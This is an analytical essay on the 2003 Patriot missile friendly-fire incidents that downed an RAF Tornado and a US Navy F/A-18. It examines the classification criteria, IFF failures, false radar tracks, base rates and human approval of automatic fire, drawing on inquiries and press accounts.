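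The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed distrusted the automatic mode partly because they did not understand how doctrine statements interact. This is harder to reconcile with Scharre's view that distrust is a sign of a careful crew, because confused operators give a captain little assurance that the statements will do what he or she intended. Montgomery names only one interviewee, a former air-defense instructor at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, so it is hard to know how common this confusion is.

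The safety record is Scharre's weakest evidence. He wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened in the nearly 30 years since USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but the U.S. Navy has since investigated the cruiser USS Gettysburg for the friendly-fire loss of an F/A-18 in December 2024. Scharre acknowledges that most of those 30 years were peaceful for Aegis ships, whereas more than 60 Patriot batteries operated amid 41,000 coalition sorties in the opening phase of the 2003 war. If other captains keep their doctrine switched off for months at a time, as Galluch did, a long period without accidents is only weak evidence that Auto-Special is safe.

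## Telling missiles from friendly aircraft

In 2003, Patriot batteries had the task of stopping ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the public summary of the Defense Science Board's Patriot report (2005). They had no orders to shoot down aircraft, so a friendly jet was in danger mainly if the software labeled it a missile or reported a nonexistent missile near it.

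### Broad and narrow criteria

The software checks a track's flight profile, including its speed, height, heading and rate of descent. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown, reports that Patriot also counts the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that a track is a missile.

Ballistic missiles are the easiest to tell from aircraft. Cruise missiles are harder, and the Arms Control Association notes that radar crews can confuse them with aircraft. Patriot shot down no Iraqi cruise missiles in 2003. An anti-radiation missile is faster than most jets, but it descends toward the radar, as does a jet landing at an airfield behind the battery.

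Suppose the software separated anti-radiation missiles from jets by speed alone. In this invented example, friendly jets average 230 m/s with a standard deviation of 30 m/s, anti-radiation missiles worldwide average 500 m/s with a standard deviation of 100 m/s, and both sets of speeds follow a bell curve.

| Speed above which the software reports a missile | Missiles missed | Jets reported as missiles |
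|---|---|---|
| 290 m/s | 1.8% | 1 in 44 |
| 320 m/s | 3.6% | 1 in 740 |
| 350 m/s | 6.7% | 1 in 32,000 |

A lower speed threshold correctly identifies more missiles but also mistakes more jets for missiles. No threshold reduces both errors as long as the software has to allow for every missile in the world. But if the enemy is known to have only one type of missile, with an average speed of 600 m/s and a standard deviation of 50 m/s, a threshold of 450 m/s misses about 1 missile in 740 and misidentifies almost no jets.

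The RAF inquiry criticized the real criteria on similar grounds. Patriot's programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria depend on good intelligence, because a battery using them could miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

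Real criteria combine several measurements, and real flights don't follow a bell curve exactly. Most errors far from the average probably come from unusual events, such as a steep dive or a bad radar measurement, so an error rate as low as 1 in 32,000 is very hard to predict from a formula.

Waiting also helps, because a jet resembles a diving missile for only part of its flight. The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing. But a missile flying at 800 m/s covers 8 km in ten seconds, so requiring a track to match the criteria for that long uses up much of the time available to stop a real missile.

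### Why a friendly aircraft may not answer

An IFF exchange works only if the interrogator sends a question, the aircraft receives it, the transponder has power and the right code, and the reply gets back. If each of these five conditions independently holds 98% of the time, about one friendly aircraft in ten does not give a valid answer.

After the war, the Army's lessons-learned center wrote that electronic identification had "too many points of failure" and that earlier exercises in the region had already shown this, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. One of those failures is that too many identification requests can overload an aircraft's transponder, so adding batteries can leave all of them with fewer replies.

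Other failures occur on the ground. The battery that shot down the Tornado could send Mode 4 queries but had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board thought the battery's lack of direct links to battalion headquarters might have made the codes harder to get. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness well known from training. Its public summary did not include a failure rate.

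A rough calculation suggests that a crew that knew only that a track had not replied should have considered it far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. The coalition flew more than 4,500 sorties for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Suppose 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, while missiles never reply. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, but there are still about 228 silent friendly sorties for each missile. Even with a failure rate of 1%, there would be about 46.

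Repeating an IFF query may not help, because a transponder that has lost power will not reply at any point in the flight, as was probably the case with the Tornado's. A second IFF mode helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Agreed routes and safe areas for friendly aircraft, which the Army's briefing recommended, are a more useful check because they do not depend on the transponder.

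An operator who sees a missile symbol may also take the lack of a transponder reply as confirmation, although the software has already used the missing reply to choose the symbol. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's misidentification on its transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working transponder would have prevented the error. Narrower criteria for classifying a track as a missile might also have prevented it, and the Army controlled only those criteria.

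### Tracks with nothing behind them

Better criteria and better transponders do not help when the radar data are wrong. A radar finds an object's distance R from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving the echo:

R = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. If the receiver picks up a pulse from another radar on a similar frequency, the computer may measure the delay from the wrong starting point. An error of 100 microseconds shifts the object's apparent position by 15 km.

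The phantom can also appear to move. If the pulses of two radars drift apart by 10 microseconds every second, the phantom's apparent distance changes at 1,500 m/s, a plausible speed for a ballistic missile. Engineers vary a radar's pulses partly to prevent such patterns, so this example illustrates the principle and is not meant as an account of what happened in Iraq.

A real aircraft can contribute to a false track. When two radars illuminate the same jet, one may pick up the other's echo and calculate the right direction but the wrong distance. If the software links that detection to a correct one made two seconds earlier and 3 km away, it computes a speed of 1,500 m/s for a jet flying at 250 m/s.

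*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed public account of false tracks in 2003. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, saw symbols appear for ballistic missiles that did not exist. Once, a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers later said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. Soldiers and commanders told Riggs they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them, so crews could not practice recognizing them.

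*Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Riggs as saying that some of the reported missiles "didn't exist at all in time and space" and that others were friendly aircraft. This comes from the same witness, so it is not independent confirmation. Riggs is less reliable on events he did not see. In the same article, he writes that both downed jets appeared as ballistic missiles and that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot screen showed an anti-radiation missile.

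### Postol's explanation

In 2004, Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's record against Scuds, offered an explanation that MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) restates. According to Postol, batteries stood so close together that some picked up radar signals from others, which produced false targets, and the software then matched those targets with real aircraft nearby. He also said the interceptors had a homing fault. After launch, they should have searched only a small area around the predicted target, but he argued that two of them made large course corrections to reach jets on very different paths.

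John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, supported the first part, telling the magazine that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. The coalition deployed up to 62 batteries, 40 of them American. MIT Technology Review says the Defense Science Board thought this was too many, but the board's public summary only calls the deployment large.

An internal Army report confirms that false missile tracks occurred. Riggs quotes it as saying that a battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion and that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The Army posted the report on a public website by mistake in November 2003, and Pike copied it before the Army took it down.

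Hawley, writing for himself, not the Army, confirms more of the argument. He attributes the false track before the F/A-18 loss to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and he says the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found none and homed in on the jet. He does not say where the interference came from, so the claim about neighboring batteries remains unconfirmed. He says the F/A-18 was in the wrong place at the wrong time, whereas Postol blames a defect in the interceptor.

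The official summaries neither confirm nor refute Postol's account. The Defense Science Board criticizes Patriot's software and displays and the defense's poor ability to match tracks from different sensors, but does not mention interference. It says investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report remains secret. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown was working. US Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, but The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) notes that Central Command's summary did not explain how.

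Postol's explanation, interference, is plausible for the F/A-18 but is not needed to explain the Tornado. According to the British inquiry, the radar tracked a real jet that happened to meet the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Hawley and colleagues blamed an "unacceptable number" of friendly engagements on track misclassification. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles could reduce errors like the Tornado's, but they would not stop interference from producing a convincing ballistic missile track.

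If neighboring radars were causing the interference, a second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because two radars that interfere with each other can both produce false tracks at the same time. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries and their command center became more confident because their reports agreed.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said of the skies over Iraq that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British" (quoted in *Patriot-Plane Postmortem*, 2003). With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even very accurate software can produce more false alarms than true ones.

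The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1. Let M be the number of missiles, S the number of friendly sorties, h the share of missiles that the software recognizes, and e the share of sorties that it mistakes for missiles. The share of missile alarms that are correct is then

h × M / (h × M + e × S)

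We assume the software recognizes 99% of missiles, so h × M is 8.91. The error rates in the table are also assumptions, because the Army has not published real ones.

| Sorties mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% |
| 1 in 4.6 million | 0.009 | 99.9% |

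If software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms during the campaign in addition to the nine true ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be wrong. For a crew to be 99.9% sure that an alarm was real, the software could average only one such mistake in about 4.6 million sorties, which is more than a hundred air campaigns of this size.

Recognizing all nine missiles, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, would raise the share of correct alarms by less than half a percentage point. Narrower criteria could raise it much more. If they cut recognition to 90% but reduced errors to 1 in 100,000, about 95% of alarms would be correct. There would be roughly four fewer false alarms over the war, but about one more missed missile. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the missile would hit and whether it carries a chemical warhead,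 so both questions are part of deciding when to allow automatic fire.

### The same software in a heavier attack

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, software that mistook 1 sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have been right in 96% of its alarms instead of 18%. With the same error rates, it would still have raised 41 false alarms, but also 891 true ones.

This explains much of what went wrong in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust its software, a design "that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". In such an attack, most missile symbols represent real missiles, delay can kill people, and friendly aircraft may well stay away. Crews trained for those conditions learn that an alarm almost always means a missile. Trusting alarms in this way was dangerous over Iraq, where friendly aircraft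 flew 41,000 sorties and there were nine missiles to engage.

Crews can learn the same wrong lesson from exercises. If half the missile alarms in a simulator are genuine, a crew that fires at every one does fairly well. The RAF board noted that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognize generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or to the particular threat from Iraq. Testing has a similar problem because it is hard to stage tens of thousands of friendly flights on a test range. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 flights would still complete a 1,000-flight test without an error 37% of the time.

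### How well sorties measure the risk

The 41,000 figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which counts 41,404 sorties over 720 hours. It leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters, so the true number of friendly flights was higher. But many of the sorties it includes were unlikely to be mistaken for a diving missile, such as those by tankers circling far from any battery. Human Rights Watch attributes 20,733 of the sorties to fighters and bombers, and the other 20,671 included refueling, transport and surveillance flights. If only fighters and bombers could cause a false alarm, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make 30% of alarms correct instead of 18%.

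The number of decisions the software made also varied from sortie to sortie. Some flights never came within range of a Patriot radar, while several batteries may have tracked others for many minutes. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot's possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. At an average of 100 observations per sortie, the total would be 4.1 million, and one error per million observations would produce the same four false alarms as one per 10,000 sorties. This calculation treats errors as independent, but they cluster, because an aircraft with a dead transponder and a threatening flight path looks suspicious each time it is observed.

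The number of false tracks not caused by aircraft depends more on how many radars are running than on how many sorties are flown. If 62 batteries had kept their radars on for all 720 hours, they would have logged 44,640 radar-hours. One false missile track per 1,000 radar-hours would then add about 45 false alarms to the four from misclassified aircraft, and only 15% of alarms would be correct. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were just 200, about 4% of missile symbols were genuine, even without counting misclassified aircraft.

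Nine of Patriot's eleven engagements were correct, but that is a poor measure of how accurate its alarms were, because crews rejected many false ones. According to Riggs's sources, one battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once the day after the F/A-18 loss. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the display and did not fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

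The number of missiles is also uncertain. Patriot engaged nine, but Iraq launched more. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites US Central Command's count of six others that crews did not engage because of where they would land. The US Air Force lists 19 surface-to-surface launches. The Arms Control Association, citing an Army report, says Patriot did not engage 14 missiles, which brings the total to 23. Four of those 14 were out of Patriot's range and one exploded soon after launch, so nine is a reasonable figure for missiles that crews needed to stop. Even if all 23 are counted, only 36% of alarms would be correct at an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

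### Anti-radiation missiles

The share of correct alarms is even lower for anti-radiation missiles, the kind that Patriot mistook the Tornado for. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, and its air force never fought. If so, M is zero, and every report of an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was false, however accurate the software.

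The newspaper does not give a source for this claim, but other evidence supports it. The U.S. Air Force rated Iraq's air arm as weak before the war, and its list of enemy actions includes anti-aircraft fire, surface-to-air missiles and rockets, active radars and surface-to-surface missiles, but no air attacks. This omission is not proof, but an anti-radiation missile fired at a coalition radar would have been a notable event, and neither the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board's summary mentions one.

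Crews did not need to know during the war that the final number would be zero to judge how likely an alarm was to be correct. Suppose planners had put the chance of a single Iraqi anti-radiation missile attack on a Patriot battery at one in ten for the whole campaign. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 sorties, they would have expected only about 2% of such alarms to be correct. Crews could have used that figure before the first shot, and it supports the RAF board's view that the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

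The real anti-radiation missiles over Iraq were American. Coalition aircraft fired 408 HARMs, the standard US type, and the Associated Press reported that an F-16 damaged a Patriot battery's radar with one after the radar locked on to the jet. Software that labeled that missile as an anti-radiation missile would have classified it correctly, even if the crew then misidentified it as Iraqi. Shooting it down would still have been legitimate self-defense because it threatened the battery.

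## The three Patriot incidents of March and April 2003

Over eleven days in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery. The fullest public official account of any of the three incidents is a six-page summary of the British inquiry into the first one. US Central Command released only summaries of its findings. The Army's board reports and the Defense Science Board's complete report remain classified, so accounts of the American side rely partly on people who read them or spoke to soldiers involved.

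### The Tornado, March 23

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two Royal Air Force jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the crew as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator. A Patriot interceptor hit the jet at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23. It was still March 22 in London, so many sources give that date. Scharre and Government Executive put the loss on March 24, which is wrong in either time zone.

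According to the Ministry of Defence, ground crew tested the jet's IFF before engine start and found it working. On the way home, Main and Williams checked the IFF switches and found them in the right positions. Main then began descending toward the base, from about 23,000 feet according to The Times. The jet was at 17,938 feet when the interceptor struck, killing both men instantly.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and an IFF query got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

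The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the jet's destruction. This is compatible with the one-minute deadline if the interceptor's flight and repeated IFF queries took up some of the three minutes. The Times explains the deadline as the jet's flying time to the battery, 16 miles away, but a jet would need to fly at about 430 m/s, well above the speed of sound, to cover that distance in a minute. At 230 m/s it would take nearly two minutes. The deadline may therefore have been when the missile the crew thought they saw would arrive.

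The descent was also fairly gentle, since losing 5,000 feet in one to three minutes at 230 m/s means a slope of only two to six degrees. If the software could classify a jet on that path as an anti-radiation missile, the inquiry board had good reason to call the software's criteria very broad.

### What the British inquiry found

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

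| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. |
| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent a crew from firing in self-defense at a friendly aircraft with a missile label. |
| Firing doctrine and training | The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. |
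| Operating without the battalion | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. |
| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures did not allow for the positions of the batteries and the reach of their missiles. |
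| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading. |

Five of the eight factors concern the Patriot battery and its rules, one concerns the jet, and two concern coalition planning and instructions.

Without its own equipment, the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The Cove adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew that knew the jets were flying as a pair would have had a strong reason to doubt that the first was a missile. The Ministry of Defence does not say whether the crew could see the other jet on their own screen.

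The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than the transponder fault, though SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* treats the two as equally important. The board thought the most likely fault was a loss of power, in which case the codes would have made no difference. The board said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The transponder fault may have lasted the whole mission. The ground check covered only Mode 4, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any IFF query during the flight, and SpaceWar reports that several radar units later said they had received no reply. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning, so Main and Williams had no reason to follow the procedure for failed IFF.

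The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's warning work for every kind of failure. Either measure would probably have revealed the fault in time for the crew to use the procedure.

Early reports put more of the blame on the two airmen. In July 2003, Government Executive wrote that the jet had reportedly failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. Riggs mentions news stories that the crew had not switched on the IFF. The board concluded that Williams had not turned it off, either by accident or on purpose. It also found that the jet had followed the published speeds and altitudes, and criticized the planning of the route.

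Two chains of command shared responsibility for that planning. An air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense, while a land headquarters in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. Both had liaison officers, but planners still took too little account of the batteries when they set the routes.

The most important finding for judging the crew's decision is that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. They didn't know that, and their training had taught them that waiting was dangerous. During a long delay, a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and possibly killed them.

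British and American officials stressed different causes. Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. Caplin (2004), a junior defense minister, told the British Parliament that the loss had no single cause, and named the criteria and the rules of engagement along with the transponder. Because transponders fail fairly often, Caplin's account is more useful for preventing another loss.

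Andrew Walker, the coroner at the Oxford inquest, was harsher. He called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticized the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He also said the battery's crew had inadequate training, whereas the RAF board had described them as fully trained. This disagreement is mostly one of wording, because the board also criticized what the training covered.

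### Who fired at the Tornado

The crew almost certainly authorized this shot. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, and Central Command says they fired in perceived self-defense. Scharre adds that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the system's wrong identification. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes soldiers acting on the system's recommendation.

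The word "autonomous" has caused some confusion. The RAF board used it to mean that the battery was operating without its battalion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that it fired automatically.

It is not certain whether the Patriot system fired on the Tornado without an operator's approval. Hawley attributes the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and writes that after the Tornado loss, batteries put their launchers on standby so that they could stay in that mode. But the batteries may have automated only their fire at ballistic missiles, as they had in the F/A-18 case, and the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The released findings do not give the setting of the mode switch. Still, the British board criticized Patriot's criteria, rules,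 doctrine and procedures, and it would probably also have reported that the system fired without approval if that had happened.

Human approval added little independent judgment. The Cove describes the tactical control officer as having no information beyond the system's recommendation. Even the missing IFF reply was not independent evidence, because the software had already used it.

### The F-16, March 24

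About a day later, a US Air Force F-16 was flying roughly 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

It is fairly certain that the F-16 fired on the Patriot battery on Monday, March 24. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* quotes a Central Command spokesman on Tuesday, March 25, about an incident on Monday, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* also gives March 24. *Machine Failing*, a journal article on software and military accidents, dates the Tornado loss to March 23 and the F-16 incident to two days later, which would be March 25. The discrepancy may come from mixing time zones, because NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also places the incident two days after the Tornado loss but counts from March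 22.

*Machine Failing* also overstates the damage when it says the pilot destroyed the battery. Central Command said the radar was damaged, and FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* describes only the radar as destroyed.

In all of these accounts, the pilot fired because the Patriot radar had locked on to the jet, but the reason for the lock is less clear. According to the Los Angeles Times, the battery was preparing to launch. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it then misidentified the jet as an enemy. If so, nobody was supervising the battery, whereas crews were supervising in both shootdowns. But Government Executive gives no source for this detail, and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention it. None of the accounts reports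 that the battery launched an interceptor.

A pilot who gets a radar warning knows that a radar is tracking the aircraft, but not whether its operators intend to fire. IFF could not help with this, because it lets a radar identify an aircraft but gives the pilot no way to identify the radar.

The Defense Science Board and the Air Force both said that the pilot near Najaf believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot, who complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis" and was relieved that one of the radars could no longer target F-16 pilots. This is good evidence that pilots feared Patriot, but it does not show that the pilot near Najaf recognized the radar as American.

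The Tornado and F-16 incidents had different shooters and technical causes, and Central Command called them "separate and distinct". In both cases, however, the shooter had to respond to an apparent attack without knowing where friendly forces were. The Defense Science Board treated that lack of shared information as a weakness of the whole air defense system.

### The F/A-18, April 2

By April, Patriot batteries had moved into Iraq with the invasion force. The 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery was covering the Army's 3rd Infantry Division near the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the route to Baghdad. According to Riggs, intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads. Since the Tornado loss, batteries had stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but kept their launchers on standby.

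Just after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18Cs were flying south to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying one of them. According to CNA (2018), a defense research organization, an E-3C radar aircraft was tracking both jets and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown, and its software had not matched its tracks to the E-3C's.

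The published accounts largely agree on what happened next:

1. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command center, which also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Riggs identifies this as Echo Battery.
3. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
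4. With the launchers no longer on standby, the system launched two interceptors within seconds.
5. White radioed that he had seen two launches, which showed as white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and tried to evade them. His father told reporters that they destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds.

The wreckage fell into a lake west of Karbala, where searchers found White's body on April 12. The Patriot crews had at first celebrated because their screens showed they had destroyed a missile.

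The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, but this is probably a loose paraphrase. Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, says the center ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to the order in Hawley's account. Riggs and CNA also describe an order to prepare the launchers, followed by an automatic launch. So a person made the launch possible, but probably nobody approved firing at this target.

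Riggs's sources said that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. At Echo, the interceptors had launched before anyone could open the display that showed whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Alpha's officers were not necessarily more careful, since they had more time because their battery was farther back, but the comparison does show that a few more seconds could be enough to catch the mistake.

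### A misclassified jet or a false track

Sources disagree about what the Patriot radar was tracking. According to CNA, the software tracked White's jet but misclassified it as a ballistic missile. Hawley also wrote in his 2007 report that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, and Central Command found that operators mistook the jet for a missile.

Ten years later, Hawley instead attributed the shot to a false missile track caused by interference, and said the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* also links false tracks to this shootdown and, like Postol, attributes them to Patriot radars operating close together.

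The misclassification version has more official support and well-placed sources. CNA bases its account on its 2005 study of combat identification in Iraq, and a CNA analyst briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance. The misclassification version also fits what Riggs's sources saw on the command center's display, which was one missile and one unknown target. Two jets would look like that if the software had mislabeled one of them. If the missile had been an extra false track, the display should have shown two unknown targets alongside it, unless the jets were so close together that they appeared as one.

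But misclassification alone does not easily explain the details of the track. Riggs reports that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo Battery. A jet in level flight does not follow a path between two such points and flies much more slowly than a ballistic missile. Some of the radar data was probably wrong, possibly because of interference.

A false track unrelated to the jets would also be unlikely to appear close enough to one of them for the interceptor to find it. Suppose the track could have appeared anywhere in a 100 km by 100 km square, and the seeker could find an aircraft within 5 km. The circle it could search would cover 0.8% of the square, so the chance that at least one of two jets was inside it would be less than 2%. Accounting for height would make this chance even smaller, but the 5 km range is only an assumption.

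The most plausible explanation is that interference corrupted the radar data, the software mixed the bad data with real detections of the jet, and the resulting track looked like a missile but stayed near the aircraft. This is an inference, but it would explain why the official findings describe a misidentified jet while Hawley describes a false track, and why the second jet also changed to a missile on the screen. Investigators may have had trouble settling the question too, since the battalion's data recorders were not working and the Defense Science Board heard an "additional assessment" of the incident as late as March 2004.

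If the software measured the jet's speed correctly and only mislabeled it as a missile, the crew could have caught the mistake with one look at the flight data. If interference also corrupted the speed, the data might have supported the missile label. Alpha Battery's officers held their fire while they examined the data on the second jet, which suggests the check was worth making.

### The proposed reprimand

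Central Command found that the soldiers had violated procedures for bringing the launchers to launch status, but did not say in its public summary which procedures or how. A spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

An Army board of inquiry was more critical, according to Hawley. It recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for failing to stop the engagement when the board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to do so. Hawley does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand.

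Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged faith in the system. Hawley also doubted they knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

Hawley is probably right, at least about aborting the interceptors. If White's father had the timing right, the director had less than ten seconds to realize that the order had caused a launch, question a track that two batteries and the command center all believed in, find the evidence against it, and order the abort. The E-3C had identified the jet as friendly, but that helped only if someone in the shelter noticed the report and connected it with the supposed missile.

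Criticism of what happened before the launch is harder to dismiss as hindsight. CNA found that the operator had not been monitoring the available information, including the jets' friendly identification, before the software labeled one of them a missile. The operator also gave the order without examining the track or knowing that the order would allow an automatic launch. These criticisms would apply even if the target had been a real missile.

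The director shared responsibility for that gap in knowledge with the commanders who had introduced the standby practice at most ten days earlier. Those commanders needed to make sure that everyone who could order the launchers to ready understood what the order would do. The proposed reprimand blamed the director for actions taken when there was the least time to think, even though the earlier mistakes would have been easier to correct.

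White's father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not want anyone punished and did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Where each incident went wrong

| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent threat | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | An enemy radar locked on to the jet | A ballistic missile heading for a battery |
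| What was really there | A friendly jet descending to its base | A US Patriot radar | A friendly jet, perhaps with false radar data |
| Why identification failed | The transponder did not answer, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | The pilot did not know whose radar it was | Patriot listed the jet as unknown although an E-3C had reported it as friendly |
| Communication problem | The battery had no direct link to its battalion | Pilot and battery did not recognize each other | The software did not match the two sets of tracks |
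| Decision to fire | The crew approved the shot | The pilot fired | The system fired after an order to ready the launchers |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Not published | Seconds |

Transponders and communications played different roles in the two shootdowns. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but no published finding attributes the loss of White's F/A-18 to its transponder, and the E-3C crew already knew his jet was friendly. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a poor connection to its battalion. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command center were in contact, and they became more confident in the same mistake because they agreed with each other.

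If the system had required a person to approve each shot, the director's order alone would not have caused the launch against the F/A-18, but the crew might still have approved it because the track looked so convincing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado very probably did have to approve the launch, and they still fired.

Each shootdown involved a false report of a missile that seemed to threaten the battery itself. Self-defense gave the soldiers a reason to act quickly, and the missile label made an unidentified track look hostile. Others in the coalition had information that could have corrected the label, but it did not reach the right people, or they did not use it.

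### Two engagements in eleven

Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so fratricides made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. Hawley gives this figure in the 2007 report and says the rate led Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, to ask for a study of the human causes.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists nine intercepts in nine attempts and reports the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft separately. The Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable success. NBC News cites a higher Central Command count of at least ten missiles shot down.

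*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. Both numbers include the F-16 incident, in which the F-16 fired, not Patriot. Without that incident, the count is two in 11, or 18%, which is the right figure for shots that Patriot fired. The 25% figure is also incomplete as a measure of dangerous encounters between Patriot and friendly aircraft, because it omits Alpha Battery's near miss.

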